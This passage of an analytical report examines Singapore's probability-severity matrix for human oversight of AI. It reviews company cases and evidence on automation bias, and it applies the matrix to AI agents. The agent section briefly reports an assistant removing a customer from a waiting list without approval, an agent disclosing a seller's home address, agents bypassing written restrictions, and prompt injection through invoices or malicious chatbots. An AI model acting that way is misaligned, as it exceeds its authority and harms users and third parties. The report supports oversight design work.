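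A blanket policy like this makes the matrix unnecessary. The policy is easy to explain to a regulator, and no manager can avoid human review by rating a system's risk as low. But it treats a minor use of AI like a loan decision. The PDPC reports no figures for HSBC's loan system. The most useful figure would be how often staff go against the score, because a reviewer who never does may be adding little.

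The Singapore technology hub of MSD, a pharmaceutical company, built a model that predicts which employees are likely to leave one of the company's offices. MSD reasoned that acting on inaccurate predictions could lead to unfair treatment, for instance over benefits, so the model only flags employees, and managers and human resources staff decide what to do. The company also excluded features such as gender and ethnicity from the model, and showed the list of employees at high risk of leaving only to selected leaders.

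Restricting access to the list may protect employees at least as well as human approval does. A manager who learns that someone will probably leave might quietly pass that person over for a promotion. Human approval would not prevent this, because the AI would have made no recommendation to reject. MSD also used the model to challenge business leaders' own predictions about who would leave.

Omada Health, a US company that runs digital programmes for people with conditions such as type 2 diabetes, chose human-in-the-loop because its health coaches need to relate to participants. The AI recommends messages, and coaches use what they know about each participant to review them before sending. Omada assessed the probability of negative health outcomes before developing its models, but the PDPC presents this as part of data management and doesn't connect it to the level of human involvement.

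Suade Labs gave the reasons closest to those behind the matrix. Its software helps financial institutions produce the reports that regulators require and analyse the effect of new rules. The PDPC reports that Suade considered what it would cost a client to break a regulation because the AI gave bad advice, which is a measure of severity. Its other reason was that interpreting the results takes legal or policy knowledge. The person overseeing the AI therefore needs that knowledge, since an untrained employee who approves its advice would meet the definition of human-in-the-loop without adding much protection.

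Suade uses a different label, human-over-the-loop, for tuning the model. It normally sets the AI to err towards false alarms rather than missed problems, but it found in its research that some users want the opposite, so people can adjust the balance. Callsign, a London-based company, also uses the label for developing its AI. Both uses resemble the first edition's definition, which was about adjusting parameters. A company could truthfully claim to have humans over the loop in this sense even if nobody supervises the decisions that affect customers.

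RenalTeam, which runs dialysis centres, worked with the national programme AI Singapore on a model that predicts which patients will need to go to hospital. For a month, nurses recorded their own predictions, and the developers later ran the AI on the same patients' data. According to the PDPC, the AI's precision was 36% better than the nurses', meaning that it raised fewer false alarms. Nurses still decide whether to act on its predictions, because an error in either direction can affect a patient's life.

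That choice is defensible. Precision measures what share of the flagged patients went to hospital, and it doesn't count the patients the AI missed. A model could improve its precision by flagging only the most obvious cases. The PDPC doesn't report how the AI and the nurses compared on missed patients, though missing a patient is the more dangerous error.

### Levels that changed after launch

Some organisations required human approval at first and reduced it later. IBM used an AI model to predict which batches of hardware were likely to be defective. Its engineers initially reviewed every prediction, but later reviewed only the batches that the model flagged as high-risk, an approach IBM called human-over-the-loop. The model's predictions were 85% consistent with actual defect rates, against a target of 80%, and the average assessment time fell from 30 minutes to a few minutes.

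Clients of TAIGER, a Singapore company whose software extracts information from documents, also check every result and correct the errors at first, then move to scheduled checks.

Starting with full review makes sense because an organisation needs a record of the AI's errors to estimate probability. It would be more reassuring to know what standard the AI had to meet before organisations cut back the reviews. IBM met its accuracy target, but the PDPC doesn't present that as the trigger, and it gives no threshold for TAIGER. IBM also ended up with the same weakness as DBS. IBM says it would rather investigate false alarms than release defective products, but its engineers no longer review a defective batch if the AI rates it as low-risk.

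Omada has since added OmadaSpark, an AI that talks to its members directly. Launched in May 2025, it provides nutrition education and guided conversations about motivation in real time, between members' contacts with their coaches, according to Omada Health's *Omada Introduces Nutritional Intelligence to Transform Food Relationships* (2025). Members can message it at any time. Care teams can read the transcripts, according to Omada Health's *What is OmadaSpark?*, but coaches don't approve its replies before members see them.

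OmadaSpark is a separate feature, so its launch doesn't mean Omada stopped reviewing the coaching messages described in the 2020 case. But someone who read only that case would get an outdated impression of how the company uses AI. A coach who reads a transcript the next day can follow up on bad advice but can't stop the member from receiving it.

### What decided the choice

As in the PDPC's food shop example, severity influenced these decisions more than probability did. MSD, Suade, RenalTeam and the polytechnic described what could happen if the AI was wrong, but none gave the likelihood of an error as a reason. The polytechnic knew its model was wrong about a quarter of the time, which is a strong argument for human review, yet it cited only the effect on students. Grab and DBS considered probability but did not publish a number.

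Grab and Visa had too many decisions to make for people to approve each one, and DBS, IBM and Sompo used AI to sort their cases largely to save staff time. The PDPC places such feasibility and efficiency considerations outside the matrix, but at several organisations they seem to have influenced the level of human oversight as much as the potential harm did.

Callsign's case shows how strongly such considerations can conflict with the matrix. The company helps banks and other clients verify their customers' identities, and works out the level of human involvement with each client. The PDPC lists the same business considerations for these clients as ISAGO does, starting with risk appetite. A bank may accept more risk on corporate transactions than on retail ones, because flagging and interrupting a company's transaction could have serious consequences, so it may choose less human intervention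 for corporate customers. A bank might also reduce human intervention to save money or to improve poor satisfaction scores.

Under the matrix, serious consequences normally justify more human involvement. Callsign reaches the opposite conclusion because in this case human intervention can itself cause the harm by delaying a legitimate payment. That concern is reasonable, but a company could also lose far more than a retail customer if an impostor gets through. A bank that followed Callsign's reasoning should estimate the losses from both delay and fraud before deciding that its largest transactions need the least human attention.

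Basing the level of human oversight on how a decision would affect the person concerned is the most transferable idea in these cases. The polytechnic and Sompo let the AI act alone when its decision favours that person, and involve a human before a decision that could harm them.

### How far the cases can be trusted

The cases are good evidence of how organisations explain their choices, but much weaker evidence that those choices reduced harm. The PDPC selected them as examples of responsible AI, and wrote in its introduction to the second volume that more organisations had come forward to share their practices. Companies with embarrassing results had little reason to volunteer. A rare exception is Microsoft's account of Tay, a chatbot it took offline soon after launch because users had taught it to behave badly.

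Several of the companies used as examples also helped shape the guidance. In the first edition, the PDPC thanked DBS, Grab, MSD and UCARE.AI for their feedback on the framework. DBS, Suade and Visa were among more than 60 organisations that contributed to ISAGO, according to IMDA. Their involvement probably made the guidance more practical, but it means their cases are not independent tests of it.

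The cases also don't show how widely organisations use the matrix. More than 15 organisations had adopted the Model Framework by January 2020, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore updates model AI governance framework*. That is close to the 15 different organisations that IMDA lists as featured in the second edition and the first compendium. An organisation can also adopt the framework without using the matrix, as HSBC's blanket policy shows.

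Even when a company has published a case about one AI system, readers may learn little from it about the company's other systems. DBS had 1,500 AI models by 2024, according to *How DBS, Southeast Asia's largest bank, is capturing the full value*, an article from Singapore's Economic Development Board. Later reports about the bank cover different systems. iTnews Asia's *DBS Bank leverages data to raise operational efficiency and customer engagement* reports that a tool for assessing transaction risk helped increase the funds saved from scams by 17%. Faridi (2026), in *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI Tools To 1,500 Bankers*, describes AI agents that help about 1,500 staff assess corporate credit. Neither report shows how much money laundering the 2020 filter missed.

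Most of the figures in the compendium measure the AI's accuracy or the time it saved, and none of the ten cases gives the share of the AI's errors that human reviewers caught. To show that a level of involvement reduced harm, a company would have to compare outcomes with and without the human check. RenalTeam came closest, but it compared the AI alone with nurses alone, and its nurses now use the AI. A letter to the editor in The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), calls on banks to do this kind of measurement.

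## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

If an organisation adds human involvement as harm becomes more severe or more probable, it assumes that people will catch the AI's mistakes. None of the ten cases above tests that assumption, but researchers have tested it in medicine, hiring and lending. People working with AI usually do better than people alone. But when the AI performs better than the person, adding the person often makes decisions worse than if the AI had decided alone.

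### Four ways that oversight fails

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Green (2022) distinguishes two forms in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*: commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert.

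Commission errors mainly threaten human-in-the-loop oversight, because a reviewer who approves everything still meets the PDPC's definition of that oversight. Omission errors threaten human-over-the-loop oversight, including arrangements like DBS's, in which staff read only the alerts the AI passes on.

Wrong suggestions from an AI can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

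People also lose attention when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) studied people who label data rather than people who review AI decisions, but both groups look for a few important items among many others. In one of its experiments, individuals missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of the items. This is a problem for human-in-the-loop oversight of an accurate AI, because far fewer than 10% of the decisions its reviewers see may contain errors.

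Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Combining several people's judgements reduced misses in almost every condition, but not in that one, because a majority vote doesn't help when each reviewer misses more than half the errors. If three reviewers each miss 55% of errors independently, a majority vote misses 57%. If one objection is enough to stop a decision, they miss only 17% but raise more false alarms.

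Taking over at short notice is a problem for human-over-the-loop oversight. The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, work out what the system was doing and choose a response before harm happens. Green notes that automating part of a job can make the rest of it harder. Still, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, mentions drivers who intervened successfully when their autonomous car was getting into danger. These cases don't show how often drivers fail, so an organisation should time some takeovers with supervisors who aren't expecting one.

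Researchers have already documented a slower problem, loss of skill, among endoscopists who use AI during colonoscopies, according to the trade magazine Medical Economics. Human-in-the-loop and human-over-the-loop oversight both depend on a person's skill, which probably fades fastest in the latter, where a supervisor may go months without deciding a case. Skill can also fade in a human-out-of-the-loop system if the staff who hear appeals no longer handle ordinary cases.

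### Doctors who received wrong advice

Training people to use AI does not reliably protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

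The doctors were free to ignore the AI, but about 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group with unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. These scores cover all six cases, so if the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

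No group in this trial worked without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than no advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 experiment, has a better comparison because some doctors saw the AI's suggested diagnosis during the consultation, while others didn't see the AI's output, although it ran in the background.

When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who didn't see the suggestion made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore come from cases where doctors would have made the AI's mistake on their own. Human review still doesn't protect the patient in those cases, because reviewers can't catch a mistake they would have made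 themselves.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what makes doctors change their minds. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with its cited sources. They judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then revise their own answers.

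CORA helped the physicians on balance, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They were less good at overseeing CORA. When it was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept that answer about 65% of the time.

That rate varied widely with how physicians judged the citations. Physicians who thought none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23 (35%). The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so something else about those questions may have made them harder. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a list of sources as a safeguard.

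### Hiring and lending decisions

The best-known experiment on lending oversight comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were earlier participants who had added up numbers as "workers" or decided how much of a loan to return as "borrowers". The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

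About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest got recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, as the professionals were equally likely to follow either AI. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those who used the generic AI favoured men and also discriminated against Italian applicants. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

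Yet even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its grades. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, so the overrides did not cancel out its discrimination.

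*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much closer agreement between people and a biased AI. In the study, 528 online participants in the United States had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four of the five candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from another racial group. The AI's recommendations were simulated. Some were based on the measured bias of real language models, and others were more extreme.

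Without AI, participants favoured White candidates for high-status jobs about half the time. The figure was 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and 9% when it recommended only non-White candidates. At more realistic levels of bias, participants' choices didn't differ significantly from the AI's. Even some participants who rated the recommendations as poor shifted towards them.

Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were up to 13% more likely to pick candidates who didn't fit the stereotype. The individual comparisons behind that figure were not statistically significant, so an employer shouldn't count on such a test.

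Differences between the two experiments could explain why one found too much reliance on the AI and the other too little. Wilson and colleagues' participants were members of the public with little time. The candidates were equally good, so following the AI didn't lower the quality of those chosen, and any single choice was defensible. The discrimination showed only across many choices, so a reviewer who sees one case at a time can't observe it. An organisation that wants to prevent it has to examine the pattern of decisions, whoever approves them.

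### When people and AI do better together

In 2022 Green surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from the advice of risk-scoring tools, but typically in harmful ways. Green argued that oversight rules can therefore do damage by making a flawed algorithm look safe and shifting the blame for its errors from the managers who chose it to the staff who operate it.

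The evidence was less one-sided than Green's conclusion. He cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that this shortfall disappears among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

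People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments, an AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People alone were 55% accurate on the reviews and 81% on the birds, and with the AI they reached 69% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

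Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse studies of generative AI, and by October 2026 they had 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. Results vary widely between studies, and the agents may have made mistakes that the small human audits missed.

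Which comparison matters depends on what the organisation does now. A hospital whose doctors make every diagnosis needs to know whether AI helps them, which it does on average. A company that could fully automate a decision needs to know whether adding a reviewer improves on the AI alone. Studies that omit the comparison with AI alone can make reviewers look more useful than they are. CORA alone was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions for which Chanda and colleagues report its accuracy. Physicians using it were right 82.6% of the time, but that figure covers all 320 questions in the study, so the comparison is only rough.

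Despite these averages, a reviewer who makes five minor decisions worse but prevents one disaster may be worth having. The averages mostly measure accuracy, which counts a trivial error as much as a fatal one. Also, in over 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after input from the AI, whereas the better designs in the lending example send people only some of the cases.

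Other studies found clear improvements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cited relevant documents for people checking whether a court should rule against a defendant who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. With the assistant, reviewers' accuracy rose by 6% and they took over 25% less time. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors improved whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own, though they did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

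In the 2026 analysis, people and AI also did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation that controlled experiments have yet to confirm. It suggests that an organisation should ask what the person can do that the AI can't before asking how many decisions the person should approve.

### What reviewers need

The PDPC's main condition for effective oversight is information, such as the factors behind a recommendation and their weights. Gaudeul and colleagues gave their professionals almost exactly this information. The screen showed how each characteristic of an applicant had affected the AI's grade, and the professionals knew which AI took account of gender. They still followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one.

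Other evidence on explanations is mixed. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations, but in 2026 they found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) draws on earlier research to offer a way to reconcile these findings: explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than working it out from scratch. A citation that takes a reviewer to the right page of a contract makes checking much easier. A list of weights usually doesn't, because it describes how the AI reached its answer without showing whether the answer is right.

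The PDPC's requirement is therefore sensible but too weak, because reviewers also need some information that the AI didn't have. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited the AI to the characteristics that the professionals could see, so the professionals had no extra facts to correct it with. In interviews, some of the professionals said that their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation. In a case study of lending, researchers at HIIG, a German research institute, also found human judgement indispensable, particularly for ambiguous applications. A reviewer who can telephone the applicant or read the original payslips is more likely to find an error than one who sees only the AI's summary.

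*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study recorded their judgements first and still gave up some correct answers. The extra step also makes each review take longer.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an AI. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they gave up a correct judgement because of wrong advice, and in 29 they corrected an error because of good advice. Time pressure didn't change the 7% rate, but it seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger. If a system is in a high cell of the matrix because of severity, larger mistakes may matter more than frequent ones.

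Formal authority to refuse is of little use to reviewers who believe their employer wants them to say yes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overriding the AI should not hurt anyone's career, as it can when managers judge staff by the number of cases they close. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were unwilling to challenge their employers' guidelines. They put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

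The same professionals wanted feedback on whether their decisions, and the AI's, had been right. Without that feedback, a reviewer can't learn which recommendations to distrust. Experience with the system is not enough. Researchers writing in the Parliament Magazine found that people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

#### Overload in the lending example

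The remaining condition is that reviewers have a manageable number of cases. The lender's ten reviewers had time for only 84% of the 10,000 monthly applications, but the estimate of review's value assumed they would catch 60% of the wrong refusals. If they rush to get through every application and the catch rate falls to 30%, they catch 60 wrong refusals instead of 120. Full review then costs S$120,000 and prevents S$90,000 of harm, so it is no longer worthwhile.

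Reviewing only the 2,000 least certain applications now looks better for applicants too. With a fifth of the work, the reviewers could plausibly keep their catch rate of 60%. They would then prevent S$126,000 of harm, S$36,000 more than by rushing through all 10,000. Errors are also more common in this group (7% compared with 2%), which may help reviewers stay alert.

Overload is hard for an institution to notice because, as *Flow-by-Flow* points out, the institution sees only the errors that its reviewers detect. At the lender, the number of corrected refusals would halve while the number of wrong refusals that reviewers missed rose from 80 to 140. A manager who saw only the corrections might conclude that the AI had improved and give the reviewers more to do. Approval fatigue, which affects people who have to confirm the actions of AI agents, is a closely related problem.

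### Checking the reviewers

The most direct way to estimate the reviewers' catch rate is to plant known errors among the real cases and count how many they find. The organisation has to plant a fair number of errors and make sure that none of them reaches a real person. If reviewers find 30 out of 50, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 72%.

Planted errors can also be too easy to catch. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, warns that they can overstate how well reviewers detect real errors. People tend to invent errors that they would notice themselves, whereas the AI's worst mistakes are plausible. Reusing errors that the AI made and that came to light later is better, though even these can't represent a type of mistake that nobody has discovered yet. Frequent planting may also keep reviewers more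 alert than usual, which improves their work but inflates the measured detection rate.

The paper's own experiment varied the AI error rate that reviewers were told. When the true rate was 30% but reviewers were told it was 3%, they checked no sources in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the documents. When they were told the true rate, they checked sources in every review and no wrong figure reached the client. The reviewers were AI models, so the result may not carry over to people, but telling staff the measured error rate is an easy precaution.

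Override rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A rate close to zero may mean that staff are rubber-stamping, which the ASEAN Guide also warns against, or that the AI is seldom wrong. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer overrides it in 2% of cases, but so does someone who overrides 2% of cases at random. Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse by rewarding needless changes. Gaudeul and colleagues' results also suggest breaking overrides down by the type of person affected, to see whether staff are adding a bias of their own.

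A second expert should therefore re-examine a random sample of both overrides and agreements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking reviewers to explain in writing why they agreed or disagreed with the AI, which gives the second expert reasoning to assess. This audit can still miss an error if both experts make it, as when the doctors independently repeated the AI's wrong diagnoses.

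Timing reviews catches the most obvious failures, such as a 20-page file reviewed in 15 seconds. But a long review may only mean that the reviewer left the file open during lunch, and a short one can be good, since the people checking default judgments became both faster and more accurate. Timing is most useful for spotting changes, such as reviews that get steadily shorter towards the end of a shift.

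Asking reviewers how much they trust the AI is a poor substitute for any of these checks. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. To detect loss of skill, an organisation can have reviewers decide some cases without the AI every few months and compare the results with earlier rounds, although people may try harder when they know they are being tested.

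If the checks show that reviewers catch few errors, the organisation should stop counting them as a safeguard. A policy brief on the EU's AI rules by ZEW (2023), a German economic research institute, advises against relying on human oversight where tests find that it fails to prevent harm. In the matrix's terms, the risk after controls is then about the same as the risk before them, so the organisation has to reduce it in some other way.

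## Applying the choice to AI agents

The lender's reviewers repeatedly make one kind of decision, whether to approve or refuse a loan. An AI agent does more varied work. Given a goal, it plans its own steps and carries them out using the files, accounts and payment systems it can reach. In one hour it might read a contract, write to a supplier and transfer money.

A single level of human involvement works badly for an AI agent. If an organisation sets the level for the agent's most dangerous action, a person has to approve every file the agent opens, but if it sets the level for the most common action, payments go out unchecked. The organisation should choose a level for each action, but it can't list every action in advance because the agent picks its own steps.

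The matrix is hard to apply to AI agents because an agent may take actions that nobody rated. The Australian Signals Directorate, which advises the country on cyber security, described an AI assistant that was booking classes for its user at a gym there (ASD, 2026). The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant couldn't undo. Anyone who rated "book a gym class" beforehand would probably have called it low severity and low probability. But the harm came from removing the other customer, which nobody had rated, and it affected someone the user had made no decision about.

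### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore launched separate guidance for agents in Davos on 22 January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) presented it as building on the 2020 Model Framework. IMDA released the current version, 1.5, of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and made a small update on 5 June. This version has the same four parts that Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) listed for the January version: assessing and limiting risks, human accountability, technical controls and the responsibilities of users. It adds risk factors, company cases and more advice on automation bias.

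The AI Verify Foundation's 2024 *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* does not use the matrix or the three levels of human involvement in its chapters on accountability, development and testing. The foundation still regards the 2020 practices as incorporated in the new framework.

For agents, IMDA defines risk as a function of likelihood and impact, which are the matrix's two axes under other names. It then lists factors for each:

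| Factors that raise the impact | Factors that raise the likelihood |
|---|---|
| The task has little tolerance for error, as with payments | The agent defines its own workflow instead of following a procedure |
| The agent can see sensitive data, especially if it remembers data between sessions | The task has many steps or needs difficult analysis |
| It can reach external systems, where it could leak data or cause disruption | It is exposed to external systems, where attackers can plant instructions |
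| It can change data as well as read it, or has a wide range of tools | An outside company supplies or runs it, which limits visibility and control |
| Its actions are hard to reverse | Several agents interact, or the system is complex in other ways |

These factors are easier to apply than a bare choice between "high" and "low", because an organisation can check, for example, whether an agent has write access to a database. But IMDA gives no weights or thresholds for them, so two organisations could score the same agent differently.

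IMDA defines an agent's autonomy partly by how much humans are involved, so scoring autonomy as a risk factor can bring back the circular reasoning in which a human check makes the risk look too low to need one. An organisation can avoid this by scoring only the agent's freedom to choose its own steps. IMDA separately asks organisations to judge the risk that remains after controls, a step missing from the 2020 section on the matrix.

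### What happened to the matrix

IMDA kept the ideas behind the matrix but not the grid:

| | 2020 matrix | 2026 agentic framework | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axes | Probability and severity of harm | Likelihood and impact | Kept |
| Grid | Four cells | None for risk | Dropped |
| Harm covered | To the person or organisation a decision is about | From any action, including data leaks and disruption to other systems | Widened |
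| Reversibility | In a footnote | A factor in impact, and a reason to require approval | Moved into the main text |
| Physical or intangible harm | In a footnote | Not among the listed factors | Dropped |
| Feasibility of human review | In a footnote | A reason to limit approval to certain steps | Moved into the main text |
| Human involvement | Three levels | Four degrees | Split up |

The new framework contains a two-by-two figure whose axes are the agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) and its autonomy. The figure doesn't measure harm, so it isn't an updated version of the probability-severity matrix. One low-autonomy corner has a coding agent that can browse the web and change files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. The corresponding high-autonomy corner has one that writes, tests and deploys code independently. The figure shows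 two changes an organisation can make, which are adding a human check to reduce autonomy and taking away a tool to reduce the action-space.

The four degrees of involvement also don't correspond one to one with the three older levels. In the strictest, a human approves every action, which is human-in-the-loop. In the loosest, the agent needs no approval and someone may audit its work afterwards, which is human-out-of-the-loop unless a human observer can stop the agent. The two degrees between them mix the older levels. In one, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment, and a person can take over at any time. In the other, it needs approval only for critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.

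### Where a person has to approve

IMDA suggests human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user adds. Its example of unusual behaviour is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Unusual behaviour is a sign that something may have gone wrong, while the first two triggers depend only on an action's consequences.

The government has taken a firmer position than the framework does. In May 2026 MDDI told Parliament that organisations "should not allow high stakes or irreversible actions to take place without human review". IMDA counts sending communications and making payments as irreversible, so a person would have to check every email and every payment. That conflicts with IMDA's option of requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, which is more workable for an agent that handles many small transactions.

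None of this is compulsory. When an MP asked whether the government would mandate meaningful human oversight of fully automated decisions that materially affect people, MDDI replied in July without making a commitment and pointed to existing laws and sector guidelines. In August, it referred a question about agents back to that reply. Tan reported in October that the government is reviewing how to adapt its frameworks to agents' greater autonomy. The government is also working with industry and other countries on safeguards and standards, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026).

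IMDA also says an approval request should be short and make the risk clear, without long logs. For some tasks, the person should be able to edit the agent's plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. High-risk approvals can require a written justification. If the agent writes the summary itself, it may be unreliable. IMDA warns elsewhere that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain what it does, so someone approving a payment should see the actual bank account number as well as the agent's description of the payment.

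### An office agent, action by action

Suppose the lender's accounts department has an agent that reads documents, drafts and sends emails, and pays invoices. It takes 500 actions a week. Sending and paying each cover several cells, so they need dividing further:

| Action | Times a week | Cell | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read documents | 300 | Low severity, low probability | Human-out-of-the-loop |
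| Draft emails | 100 | Low severity, high probability | Human-out-of-the-loop |
| Send standard acknowledgements | 60 | Low severity, low probability | Human-over-the-loop |
| Send other emails outside the company | 20 | High severity, low probability | Human-in-the-loop |
| Pay a known supplier up to S$1,000 | 14 | Low severity, low probability | Human-over-the-loop |
| Pay a known supplier more than S$1,000 | 4 | High severity, low probability | Human-in-the-loop |
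| Pay a new supplier or a changed bank account | 2 | High severity, high probability | Human-in-the-loop |

The agent can write drafts without human review, even if they often contain mistakes, because a draft has no effect until the agent sends it. For small payments, the agent could queue the day's transfers and, at five o'clock, release those that a bookkeeper hasn't cancelled.

Emails that go beyond a standard acknowledgement have a separate row because they are more dangerous than they look. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent handling an online marketplace sale that gave a buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.

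The S$1,000 limit comes from the earlier break-even formula. This example assumes that each action has a 0.1% chance of a harmful error, the approver catches 60% of errors, and a one-minute approval costs S$1. Approval is then worth its cost when the possible loss exceeds S$1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.6), or about S$1,670, so a limit of S$1,000 leaves some margin.

An action in one row can also affect the risk of an action in another. Reading a supplier's invoice is harmless by itself, but the file could contain hidden instructions to pay a different account. IMDA reports that when Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer, instructions from a malicious chatbot sometimes led the agent to open arbitrary web addresses. The low rating for reading is therefore safe only if something other than the agent checks the payment details.

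Finally, the lender needs a rule for actions missing from the table, such as deleting a supplier's record. IMDA advises refusing by default when an agent tries something new that no approval policy covers, or when the human approver is unreachable. The lender should build this rule and its payment limits into the payment and email systems, because IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" restrictions that exist only in its written instructions. Even a good default might not have stopped the gym assistant, since the software would have had to distinguish removing another customer from making a booking.

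### How small risks add up

An error rate of 0.1% sounds low, but the agent acts 500 times a week. If errors are independent, the chance that every action goes well is 0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The lender therefore has about a 39% chance of at least one harmful error each week, and should expect about 26 such errors a year. To bring the weekly chance below 5%, it would need an error rate of about one in 10,000. An organisation that rates each action separately could correctly rate every one "low probability" even if the agent regularly causes harm.

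Errors are often not independent. In IMDA's example, an agent invents a stock figure and then orders too much or too little in later steps. Suppose the 500 actions form 100 tasks of five steps each, and in 0.1% of tasks all five steps go wrong together. The chance of at least one error in a week drops to about 10%, but each failure brings five harmful actions. The expected number of errors is still one every two weeks. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of having any errors in a week and understates how bad the worst week could be.

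### Why approving everything doesn't help

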